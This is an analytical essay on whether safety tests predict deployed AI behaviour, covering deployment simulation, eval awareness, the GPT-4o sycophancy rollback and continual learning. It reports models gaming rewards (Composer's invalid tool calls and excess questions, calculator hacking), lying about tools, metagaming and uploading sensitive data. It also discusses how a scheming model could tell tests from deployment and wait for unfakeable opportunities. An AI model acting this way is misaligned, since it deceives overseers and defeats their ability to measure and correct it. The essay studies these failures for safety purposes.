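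The interventions can't rule out silent recognition either. Editing a chain of thought changes only what the model has written. Suppressing a feature affects only the directions that the experimenters thought to look for, and the network may represent the same information elsewhere. In the financial crimes test, Sonnet 4.5 still did nothing wrong when each of the directions was suppressed. It may be honest about money, or it may have recognised the test in some other way.

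The 8–9% on the honeypots cannot serve as an estimate of misbehaviour in deployment either. It could be too low if some recognition survived the suppression, or too high if suppression also impaired the model's judgement about suspicious requests. The honeypots are also much more tempting than most user requests. Learning how a model behaves in real use requires comparing the test results with records of that use, and the comparison can reveal a difference even if nobody can detect the recognition behind it.

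## Forecasts of behaviour checked against real use

Comparing a model's test results with its behaviour in use requires records of both. Hospitals record what happens to their patients, so they can check a software company's claims about a medical model. In one such check, a sepsis prediction model's performance in use differed widely from the company's claims.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems released a model that scores a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites. Validations by outsiders, including one that Andrew Wong and others published in 2021, were less favourable. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC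 of 0.65. Results varied from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests three reasons for the poor results. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, although a doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection already. Epic had compared the predictions with non-clinical labels of who had sepsis. The model also generalised poorly to other hospitals. Only this last reason is distribution shift, since the labels are part of how the model is scored. A validation at a new hospital with clinical labels changes both the hospital and the labels, so it can't show how much each contributed to the fall in performance.

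In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital could fine-tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, using predictions the model had made in real time. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. In the test, the new version scored 0.82 at one health system, slightly below that range, and 0.85 to 0.92 at the other three. The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

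Those figures treat each hospital visit as one item. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse who sees an alert wants to know whether the patient is about to develop sepsis. For predicting sepsis within four hours of each score, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases over the whole visit, sepsis followed within four hours for only 2 to 4% of the scores above the threshold. The study also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using such early scores. This removed 9.8% to 30.1% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site.

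These validations came after hospitals had started using the model. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A company that runs a chatbot can attempt the comparison earlier, because it has records of how people used the previous model. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which uses those records to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

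1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest. The part that remains is the prefix.
2. Have the new model, called the candidate, write the next reply.
3. Search these replies with an automated audit for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind on the list, write instructions for a grader and freeze them. Then have the grader label the replies, and record the share it flags as the forecast.
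5. If the company releases the model, run the same grader on real conversations with it and compare the two rates.

The prefixes occur in the sample about as often as in real use, so the average needs no importance weights if people ask the new model for much the same things as the old one.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine concerned dishonest or otherwise misaligned conduct, such as inventing the results of a tool. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking. The sample excluded business customers, Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

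Only the GPT-5.4 forecast was made without knowledge of the outcome; those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The researchers registered a version of the GPT-5.4 forecast on 6 March 2026, before release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release. Nobody on the team looked at the production outcomes until 21 April.

### How accurate the forecasts were

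The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test made of real prompts that had previously caused failures. Among content categories whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

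These percentages stand for 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, pooled over three releases. Three of the 13 cases were in the extremism category, where Challenging Prompts had found no failures in any model and so could not predict a change. Without extremism, the scores are 9 and 7 out of 10. Including small changes as well makes them 17 and 16 out of 24. Much of the simulation's advantage therefore comes from the extremism category. The older test's inability to predict changes there is a weakness, but a better set of extremism prompts might have removed it.

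Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Across all the releases, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour with a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some categories are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that separates the common categories from the rare ones will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

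Williams and colleagues had in fact registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this naive forecast of no change. They scored each forecast *p* against the observed rate *θ* with

−[*θ* ln *p* + (1 − *θ*) ln(1 − *p*)],

where lower is better and the penalty is severe if *p* is close to zero for something that does happen. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, so the hypothesis had no support (*p* = 0.66).

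Because common behaviours dominate this average, three categories largely decided the result. The simulation was very accurate on lying about tools, forecasting 198 cases per 100,000 when the real rate was 207 and GPT-5.2's had been 65. It was poor on fabricated facts, forecasting 127 when the real rate was 322, close to GPT-5.2's 268. The third category was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 per 100,000, and the real rate of 35.2 was about 21 times that. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2.

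The simulation did better where rates had moved a lot. It came closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. But selecting those 11 categories biases the comparison against the no-change forecast, which by definition was wrong by at least that factor in all 11. Developers also can't select categories this way before release, because they don't yet know which rates will change.

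The simulation gave more accurate rates than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not call this result confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. The baseline was also weak because they converted test scores into real rates by fitting a line to only three earlier models in each category, and such a line can extrapolate badly. For non-violent wrongdoing, the baseline predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 when the real rate was 11.4.

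### Changed conversations and unfaithful simulation

A forecast can fail because people talk to the new model differently, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. After release, the developer can separate these by running the simulation again on the new model's own conversations. Write *r*(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 replies to GPT-5.2's old conversations, which is the forecast, and *r*(5.4 → 5.4) for the rate when it replies again to its own. Then

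real rate / forecast = [real rate / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4 → 5.2)].

In the fraction real rate / *r*(5.4 → 5.4), the model and the conversations are the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the simulated environment. In *r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4 → 5.2), only the conversations differ. The two errors can partly cancel. If the real rate is 30, the rerun *r*(5.4 → 5.4) is 10 and the forecast *r*(5.4 → 5.2) is 20, the environment error is a factor of 3 and the conversation error is a factor of 1/2. The forecast is then off by a factor of only 1.5.

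For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 there. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from what serves real users, a problem they have since fixed. Problems with tools are harder to fix, since a web search returns different pages a month later. A behaviour that consists of misusing a browser is likely to depend on how the browser responds.

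The small conversation error is reassuring only for releases like these, in which each model followed the last within months in the same product. A model with new abilities could attract quite different requests. Even with the same model, rates changed from week to week, and for the median category they changed more than they did between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed the model's standing instructions during those weeks, so the weekly changes aren't due to users alone.

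The split also leaves out grading errors that affect both simulation and production. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts in both, the forecast looks perfect even though both measured rates are half the true rates. Step 5 doesn't catch this because it only checks the forecast against the grader's later verdicts.

A constant bias in the simulation does less harm if the developer compares two simulated rates. For hate, the simulation gave 14.3 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4, when the real rates were 17.8 and 39.0. Both simulated rates were too low, but they correctly showed an increase. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports its forecasts as comparisons of this kind. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about as much disallowed content overall. By then the median environment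 error, measured on GPT-5.5, had fallen to a factor of 1.2. However, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened.

### Old public conversations

Researchers outside the company don't have its records, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat as a substitute. This public collection contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, from users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues had newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

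Some errors were much larger than average. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude). Errors were about 37 times as large in six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, including lying about tools and claiming to work in the background, as in the rest. WildChat contains little work of this kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. WildChat prompts still elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, although no such behaviour existed when people wrote them.

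Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0 and made the forecasts for concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies by how often a judge found anything wrong with their replies to WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also appear in a ranking based on Petri, which invents scenarios to draw out serious misconduct, and the two rankings put them in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.97). This may be because ordinary chats reveal something about high-stakes behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll think Petri's overall scores may instead mostly reflect common failures, such as inventing facts or complying too readily. If so, the agreement is little evidence about the rare conduct that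 Petri was meant to find.

### Whether a model can tell the simulation from real use

Replaying real conversations should remove most of the cues that reveal an invented test. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2, using production traffic, simulated traffic and a set of conventional tests. In each case they asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether the transcript came from real use or an evaluation. They also had monitors search the chain of thought for remarks about being in an alignment test and for metagaming.

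| Measure | Production | Simulation | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled an evaluation when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 100% | 98.9–100% |
| Remarks about an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The detector relied mainly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the production conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The 26.8% figure was raised by one test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which supplied more than half of that group's transcripts and had a rate of 43.7%. In several other alignment tests, the model made no such remarks.

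Remarks expressing suspicion were rarer in the simulation than in production. In the comments on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply attributes the difference to unexpected events, such as a tool returning an error or a file changing since the model last looked at it. These events make a model suspicious in real use, and a simulation without realistic tools may contain fewer of them.

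The similar rates of 5.4% and 5.1% show that a detector looking for tests finds equally few in simulated and real traffic, but they do not prove that a model can't distinguish the two. A model that knew what the simulation's defects looked like could perhaps tell them apart without calling either an evaluation, and checking this would require a direct comparison. The experiment also had GPT-5.2 continue its own conversations. In a real forecast, an older model wrote the earlier replies, and the candidate might notice that they aren't in its style.

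Williams and colleagues directly compared simulated and real sessions for coding agents, which are harder to simulate because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Letting an unreleased model act on the company's live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so another language model simulated the tools' responses. A discriminator based on GPT-5.4 was then given a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it picked wrongly only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. The discriminator's error rate rose to 49.5%, where 50% is chance. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions in this environment,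 it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use.

OpenAI has since used the method on newer agents. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about one in 400 coding tasks drawn from employees' work, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services.

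### Tests have to be safe

Any claim that a test is indistinguishable from use faces a more basic objection. Developers have to test a model they don't yet trust somewhere it can do little harm, but to be useful after release, the model needs some power to affect the world, which also lets it do damage. Test and deployment therefore differ in how much harm the model can do, which is the difference that matters to a model with harmful aims. Such a model could behave well by default and misbehave only in situations that no tester could safely have created. It would need to recognise only a few real opportunities to do harm, rather than classify every situation correctly.

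The same obstacle affects attempts to measure whether a model can recognise a test. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, an online essay, points out that measuring this directly would require deploying the model, which is unsafe until someone has established that the model isn't scheming. A tester can build a fake test and a fake deployment and see whether the model tells them apart, but both are tests, and a capable model might treat them both as tests.

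The objection has little force against a single replayed chat message. The candidate receives the same text as it would in use, and it writes its reply before anything determines whether a person will see it. In the terms of Santos-Grueiro's theorem, the input carries almost no information about the regime. An agent, however, can start gathering such information with its first action. It can look up a server, check whether an email has arrived, or see whether a change it made is still there, and a simulator has to invent a consistent answer each time. The discriminator's near-chance result is evidence that current simulators do this well enough that GPT-5.4 can't reliably distinguish them from real use. A stronger model that chose its own actions to find out whether it was in a simulation would be a harder test.

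*Bounding eval awareness* proposes having a team of trusted experts do the probing instead. They work in both kinds of environment, including one with real internet access and computing resources, and try to tell which is which. The team can also fine-tune a language model to classify the transcripts, since models are sometimes much better than people at inferring from a short text who or what produced it. If the team and the classifier both fail, a model of roughly human ability would probably fail too. The comparison is stricter than necessary in some ways, because people can notice things a model might not, such as a simulated user answering too quickly.

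The essay reports no trial of this procedure and names several weaknesses. The classifier is given only what the people chose to look at. A model that reads text equally well might have used its first impressions to look somewhere more revealing, which the essay calls the main gap. Expert time is also expensive, and the argument doesn't extend to systems well beyond human ability. Testers could first try cheaper versions, such as using a classifier that reads only the prompt, or using transcripts from a model already in public use. If the classifier succeeds in these versions, the test is unrealistic, but a failure proves little.

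One reader raised the further difficulty that a model that needs only one opportunity can wait for a situation too complicated for anyone to have faked. If one deployment in 100 million is like that, a billion deployments will include about ten, but a team that samples 1,000 of them has a chance of about one in 100,000 of seeing any. The team could look for such situations deliberately, but it would have to guess which ones a model would treat as real.

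### Rare and severe failures

Sampling can miss rare failures even without any concealment by the model. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, that failure would happen about ten times a day. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

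Finding an unknown kind of failure takes more than one example. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. Their sample of about 700,000 conversations would contain about 20 cases of a behaviour at that rate. They assumed that the automated audit detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new kinds. The audit found no new kinds. The only evidence that it can detect new behaviours is that, applied retrospectively, it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. That behaviour was fairly common, and the model's reasoning may have made it easy to spot. Deliberate deception is harder to grade if the chain of thought doesn't reveal the intention.

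The forecasts also count replies without weighting them by harm. A hundred needless requests for confirmation count for more than one reply that helps somebody plan a murder, unless the developer sets a separate limit for each category. The simulation generates one reply at a time, so it could miss harm that builds up over a long exchange, although Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they tried simulating several turns.

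One proposal is to sample dangerous conversations more heavily and then correct for it with importance weights. If 1% of prefixes produce nearly all the serious failures, a sample of only those prefixes gives about 100 times as many failures to study, and dividing by 100 recovers the overall rate. But this requires knowing which 1% to choose. The correction also fails for situations absent from the old conversations, such as a model's first access to a new tool. Adversarial tests can create such situations before release, but the resulting conversations look more like tests.

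## When deployment changes what is trained next

Deployment simulation uses old conversations to forecast how a finished model will behave. Developers also use conversations to decide what the next model should learn. Users then help select the system's policy, and they can influence every level of that selection, from training updates to release and reuse. In April 2025, users' approval affected both the training of a ChatGPT model and the decision to release it.

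### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April, used these ratings as an additional reward signal in reinforcement learning. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

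OpenAI combines many reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. Its early assessment was that the update had weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also included changes to memory and data freshness, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

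Changes that each look harmless can combine badly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If one new signal gets a quarter of the total weight, the honest answer still leads by 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. If each gets a quarter, the flattering answer leads by 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. Testing either signal alone would not reveal the reversal. OpenAI's account gives no weights and no experiment that removes one change at a time, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

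Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and none of the tests used for release decisions tracked it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

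The scoring rule is a better explanation for the failure than an unrealistic test, since the trial users came from the real deployment distribution. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and training had already rewarded the model for thumbs ratings. The trial therefore used new conversations but partly repeated a measure used in training. The expert testers' impressions were a more independent check.

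OpenAI monitored the update for two days after the rollout and, because of what it saw, changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That may help, but a user who enjoys flattery could also be satisfied over the long term.

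In its fuller account in May, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results are good. It planned to give testers' impressions more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch.

A reward based on users' preferences can also fail in a way that users dislike. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes social chatbots that developers improved from version to version, using A/B tests of engagement and a reward model that predicted people's preferences. In one set of comparisons between successive versions, the reward model predicted that the newer version would win 53.6% to 57.6% of the time, but human evaluators preferred it only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. The chatbot got worse in version 12, which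 the developers attribute to overfitting the reward model. Engagement tests can detect failures that make people use a chatbot less, but they are much less likely to detect flattery that makes people use it more.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A deployed model can also change the data its developers later judge it on, even if its parameters stay fixed. Perdomo and colleagues introduced this idea to machine learning in 2020 under the name performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the same side road to everyone leaving a concert. The road fills with cars and is no longer the fastest route, although nobody has tried to game the app.

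A useful prediction can look wrong because people acted on it. Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, those students graduate, and a simple accuracy test counts the predictions as mistakes.

Let *D*(*θ*) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters *θ*, and let Risk(*θ*, *D*) be the model's average loss on a distribution *D*. A model *θ*ₛ is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

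*θ*ₛ minimises Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*ₛ)) over all *θ*.

A model *θ*ₒ is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model faces the data that its own deployment would produce:

*θ*ₒ minimises Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) over all *θ*.

Stability can be checked by comparing models on a fixed distribution, but checking optimality requires knowing how deploying each model would change the distribution.

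Suppose a bank predicts a single default rate *θ* for a group of similar borrowers and charges more interest when *θ* is high. The extra interest makes loans harder to repay, so the actual default rate is 0.1 + 0.5*θ*. If the bank starts by predicting 40%, 30% of the borrowers default. It retrains on the new data and predicts 30%, and 25% default. After another retraining it predicts 25%, and 22.5% default. The predictions approach a stable point of 20%, where 20% of borrowers default and retraining no longer changes the prediction.

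If the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), the average loss at the stable point is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. A prediction of 0% would lead to a default rate of 10% and an average loss of 0.10. For any prediction *θ*, the average loss is 0.1 + 0.3*θ*, so 0% is the performatively optimal prediction. It is wrong about the default rate, but half as many borrowers default as at the stable point.

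Testing the stable model on current data would not reveal this, because the model predicts a 20% default rate and 20% of borrowers do default. A tester would have to know what would happen at other interest rates. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that stable points can be arbitrarily far from optimal. In one of its examples, the methods for finding stable points converge on the model with the highest loss after deployment.

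Even the optimal model may be bad for the people it affects. If interest has a stronger effect on defaults and the default rate is 0.1 + 0.9*θ*, the optimal prediction is 100%. Everyone then defaults, so the model is always right and its loss is zero. The loss measures only whether the predictions are correct, not whether borrowers can repay.

The basic theory also assumes that the world's response to a model doesn't depend on earlier models. This seems unrealistic for chatbots because their users form habits, and Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss extensions that drop the assumption. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI noted that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Sycophancy probably does more harm in such conversations, so the same policy could become riskier as people's use of it changes.

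### Answers that people keep

People post useful answers from models online and add working model-written code to their projects. Developers may later train new models on this material. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, simulated this process over five generations, starting with Qwen3 4B. In each generation, the model tried to solve 1,000 planning tasks in each of three domains, including Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. A program discarded the incorrect plans, standing in for users who share only what works. The researchers then trained the next generation on the correct answers collected so far, keeping only the one with the shortest plan for each task.

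The number of tasks solved rose by 196% in two domains and 401% in the third. The models worked on the same tasks that supplied their training examples, so part of the gain may come from repeating earlier solutions. Later generations also found longer plans than the base model had, which suggests that they had learned more than how to repeat those solutions.

Nobody defined a reward, but Corrêa and colleagues prove that this procedure is a form of reinforcement learning. Let *r* be 1 if users keep an answer and 0 if they discard it. The average reinforcement learning update is proportional to

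E[*r* ∇ ln *π*(*y* | *x*)] = *P*(kept) × E[∇ ln *π*(*y* | *x*) | kept].

Fine-tuning on the kept answers moves the parameters in the direction of the second factor, so the two updates differ only in size. A similar result, with importance weights, holds for answers from earlier generations.

Users' choices thus act as an unwritten scoring rule, which Corrêa and colleagues warn could conflict with safety training. OpenAI could identify and remove a reward based on thumbs ratings, but a developer who trains on web text may not know why people kept some answers and deleted others. The filter in the experiment was always right, but real users sometimes share wrong answers that sound convincing, and training on those would reward the model for sounding convincing.

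### Failures that become training targets

When users or monitors catch a new kind of misbehaviour, developers can turn examples of it into a test and train later models until they pass. AI agents have begun to do some of this work. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce known failures, such as sycophancy and political bias, with little human help. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 to propose training methods, try each for about 30 minutes and improve scores on safety benchmarks over many attempts. But Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too recent for any benchmark to measure.

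Suppose a model has 100 kinds of failure, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. In each round, monitors have a 90% chance of catching each obvious kind and a 10% chance of catching each subtle kind, and developers completely fix every kind that is caught. On average, monitors catch 50 kinds in the first round, 9 in the second and 4.5 in the third, while the number present at the start of each round falls from 100 to 50 to 41. By the third round, the number caught has fallen by 91%, but the number present has fallen by only 59%, and nearly all the remaining kinds are subtle.

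In this example the fixes still make the model better, because they never create a subtle failure. If a quarter of the fixes only made a failure harder to notice, there would be 57.5 subtle kinds after the first round instead of 45. The essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes this happening at a software company, where managers want fewer error messages, so developers stop displaying them and the program fails silently. The essay argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same flaw, since it rewards whatever looks good to a person.

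This argument is too pessimistic if most fixes work. As with training against a detector, the result depends on how often training removes a behaviour rather than hiding it.

This loop could favour policies that misbehave only when nobody appears to be monitoring, a type of misbehaviour described in OpenAI's study of metagaming. Such misbehaviour rarely enters a test, so developers will catch it and train against it less often than they would if the policy misbehaved everywhere. It may therefore survive many rounds of correction.

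Current use shows little sign of this. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness of being in deployment. These figures count only metagaming that appeared in what the models wrote. OpenAI has become much more cautious about overfitting to tests made from production data, although it still considers them worth running.

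Developers can reduce the problem by looking for failures that nobody has reported. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used AI judges to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and to look for something the model had done to cause it. The model was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behaviour in these conversations as in others. In one, it did not check what the user wanted before supplying code that deleted entire rows of a spreadsheet. The judges also found some misbehaviour that users appeared not to have noticed.

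Searching by mood still misses many violations. If users' moods get worse in 10% of conversations, and these are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they account for only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9) = 18% of the conversations with violations. Sycophancy may be especially hard to find this way, because flattered users may leave in a better mood. Sheahan says that OpenAI uses mood to guide the search and not as a training target. Rewarding models for keeping users cheerful would make mood less useful for finding violations and could encourage more flattery.

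### A simulation of selection by tests

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates what happens when test results determine which models influence the next generation. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs". A belief has a true value *v*, which is positive if it does good in the world, and an alignment signal *a*, which is positive if it improves the test score. The correlation between the two is *ρ*. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it does harm but improves the score (*v* < 0 and *a* > 0), so the term does not imply intent to deceive.

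A model with test score *F* is chosen as a parent with a probability proportional to e^(*βF*), where *β* is the strength of selection. In the simplest version, its descendants inherit its beliefs unchanged. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*)/2*π*,

or 25% when *ρ* is 0 and about 10% when it is 0.8. After selection with *ρ* at 0, the share averaged 34.7%, because harmful beliefs that did well on the test survived along with the good ones. When *ρ* was 1, no deceptive beliefs remained. Stronger selection mostly made the population settle faster. Across the values of *β* that Eicher tried, the final share of deceptive beliefs varied only from 19.0% to 21.4%.

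Later versions added mutation, which replaces some inherited beliefs with random ones, and let the tests change. Gradually improving the test's correlation with true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points. On its own, adapting the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered average true value. Combining mutation, adaptive questions and a steadily improving test reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points and raised average true value. Eicher did not test the components in pairs, so it isn't clear that all three are necessary.

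When beliefs came from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive cluster, and the deceptive cluster supplied only 10% of them, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 31.8%. The actual increase was probably smaller than the difference between these figures, because the 10% counts only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the 31.8% counts all beliefs that do harm and improve the score. The neutral cluster is centred on values only slightly above zero, so it probably also contains many such beliefs.

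The simulation contains no real AI models. Its beliefs are separate items with fixed values, each model has the same number of them, and the starting distributions are not measured from real systems. The importance of *ρ* is also largely built in, since *ρ* defines how well the test tracks true value. Harmful effects reduce a simulated model's chance of reproducing only through the test. By contrast, OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days because of how it behaved in use. The simulation therefore best represents harm that nobody notices after release.

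### When the tested parameters are no longer in use

Most developers train a model, freeze its parameters, test it and then deploy it, so users get the parameters that were tested, at least until the next update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if models kept learning from users instead. Their parameters would change during use, which doesn't happen when a chatbot remembers a user's name by looking it up.

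In the essay's main example, a coding assistant passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with it, so it becomes better at exploiting them. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many turn out to have legitimate reasons, so it gradually refuses less. Learning new material can also overwrite safety training, which is stored in the same parameters. The original test results may then no longer hold, even though nobody has attacked the system.

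According to the essay, frontier models do not yet learn continually at scale. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, has come close with its coding model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects users' responses to the current checkpoint, converts them into rewards, updates the parameters, tests the new checkpoint and releases it if the results are good. At that speed, a three-week outside evaluation would end about 100 checkpoints after the one it examined.

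Jackson and colleagues chose this method partly because computers are easier to simulate than the people who use them. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These measures are probably similar to the reward used in training, so the gains are weaker evidence than gains on an independent measure would be.

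Composer also learned to exploit the reward. At first, Cursor discarded training examples that contained invalid tool requests. The model began making these requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided negative rewards. Jackson and colleagues describe this as deliberate, but it could happen without any plan. If updates make every other response to a hard task less likely, an invalid request becomes more likely, even though it never earns a reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid requests as failures.

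Composer later learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. It made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to hide and that each attempt acts as a bug report, but this is true only of attempts that someone notices. Cursor found the excess questions through monitoring and might have missed a subtler change.

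A measure can also improve because a model acts less often. Cursor's earlier Tab model, which suggests code as people type, learned from users in a similar way. A new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If people worked as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Fewer interruptions may be a benefit, but the higher acceptance rate alone does not show that the model gave more help.

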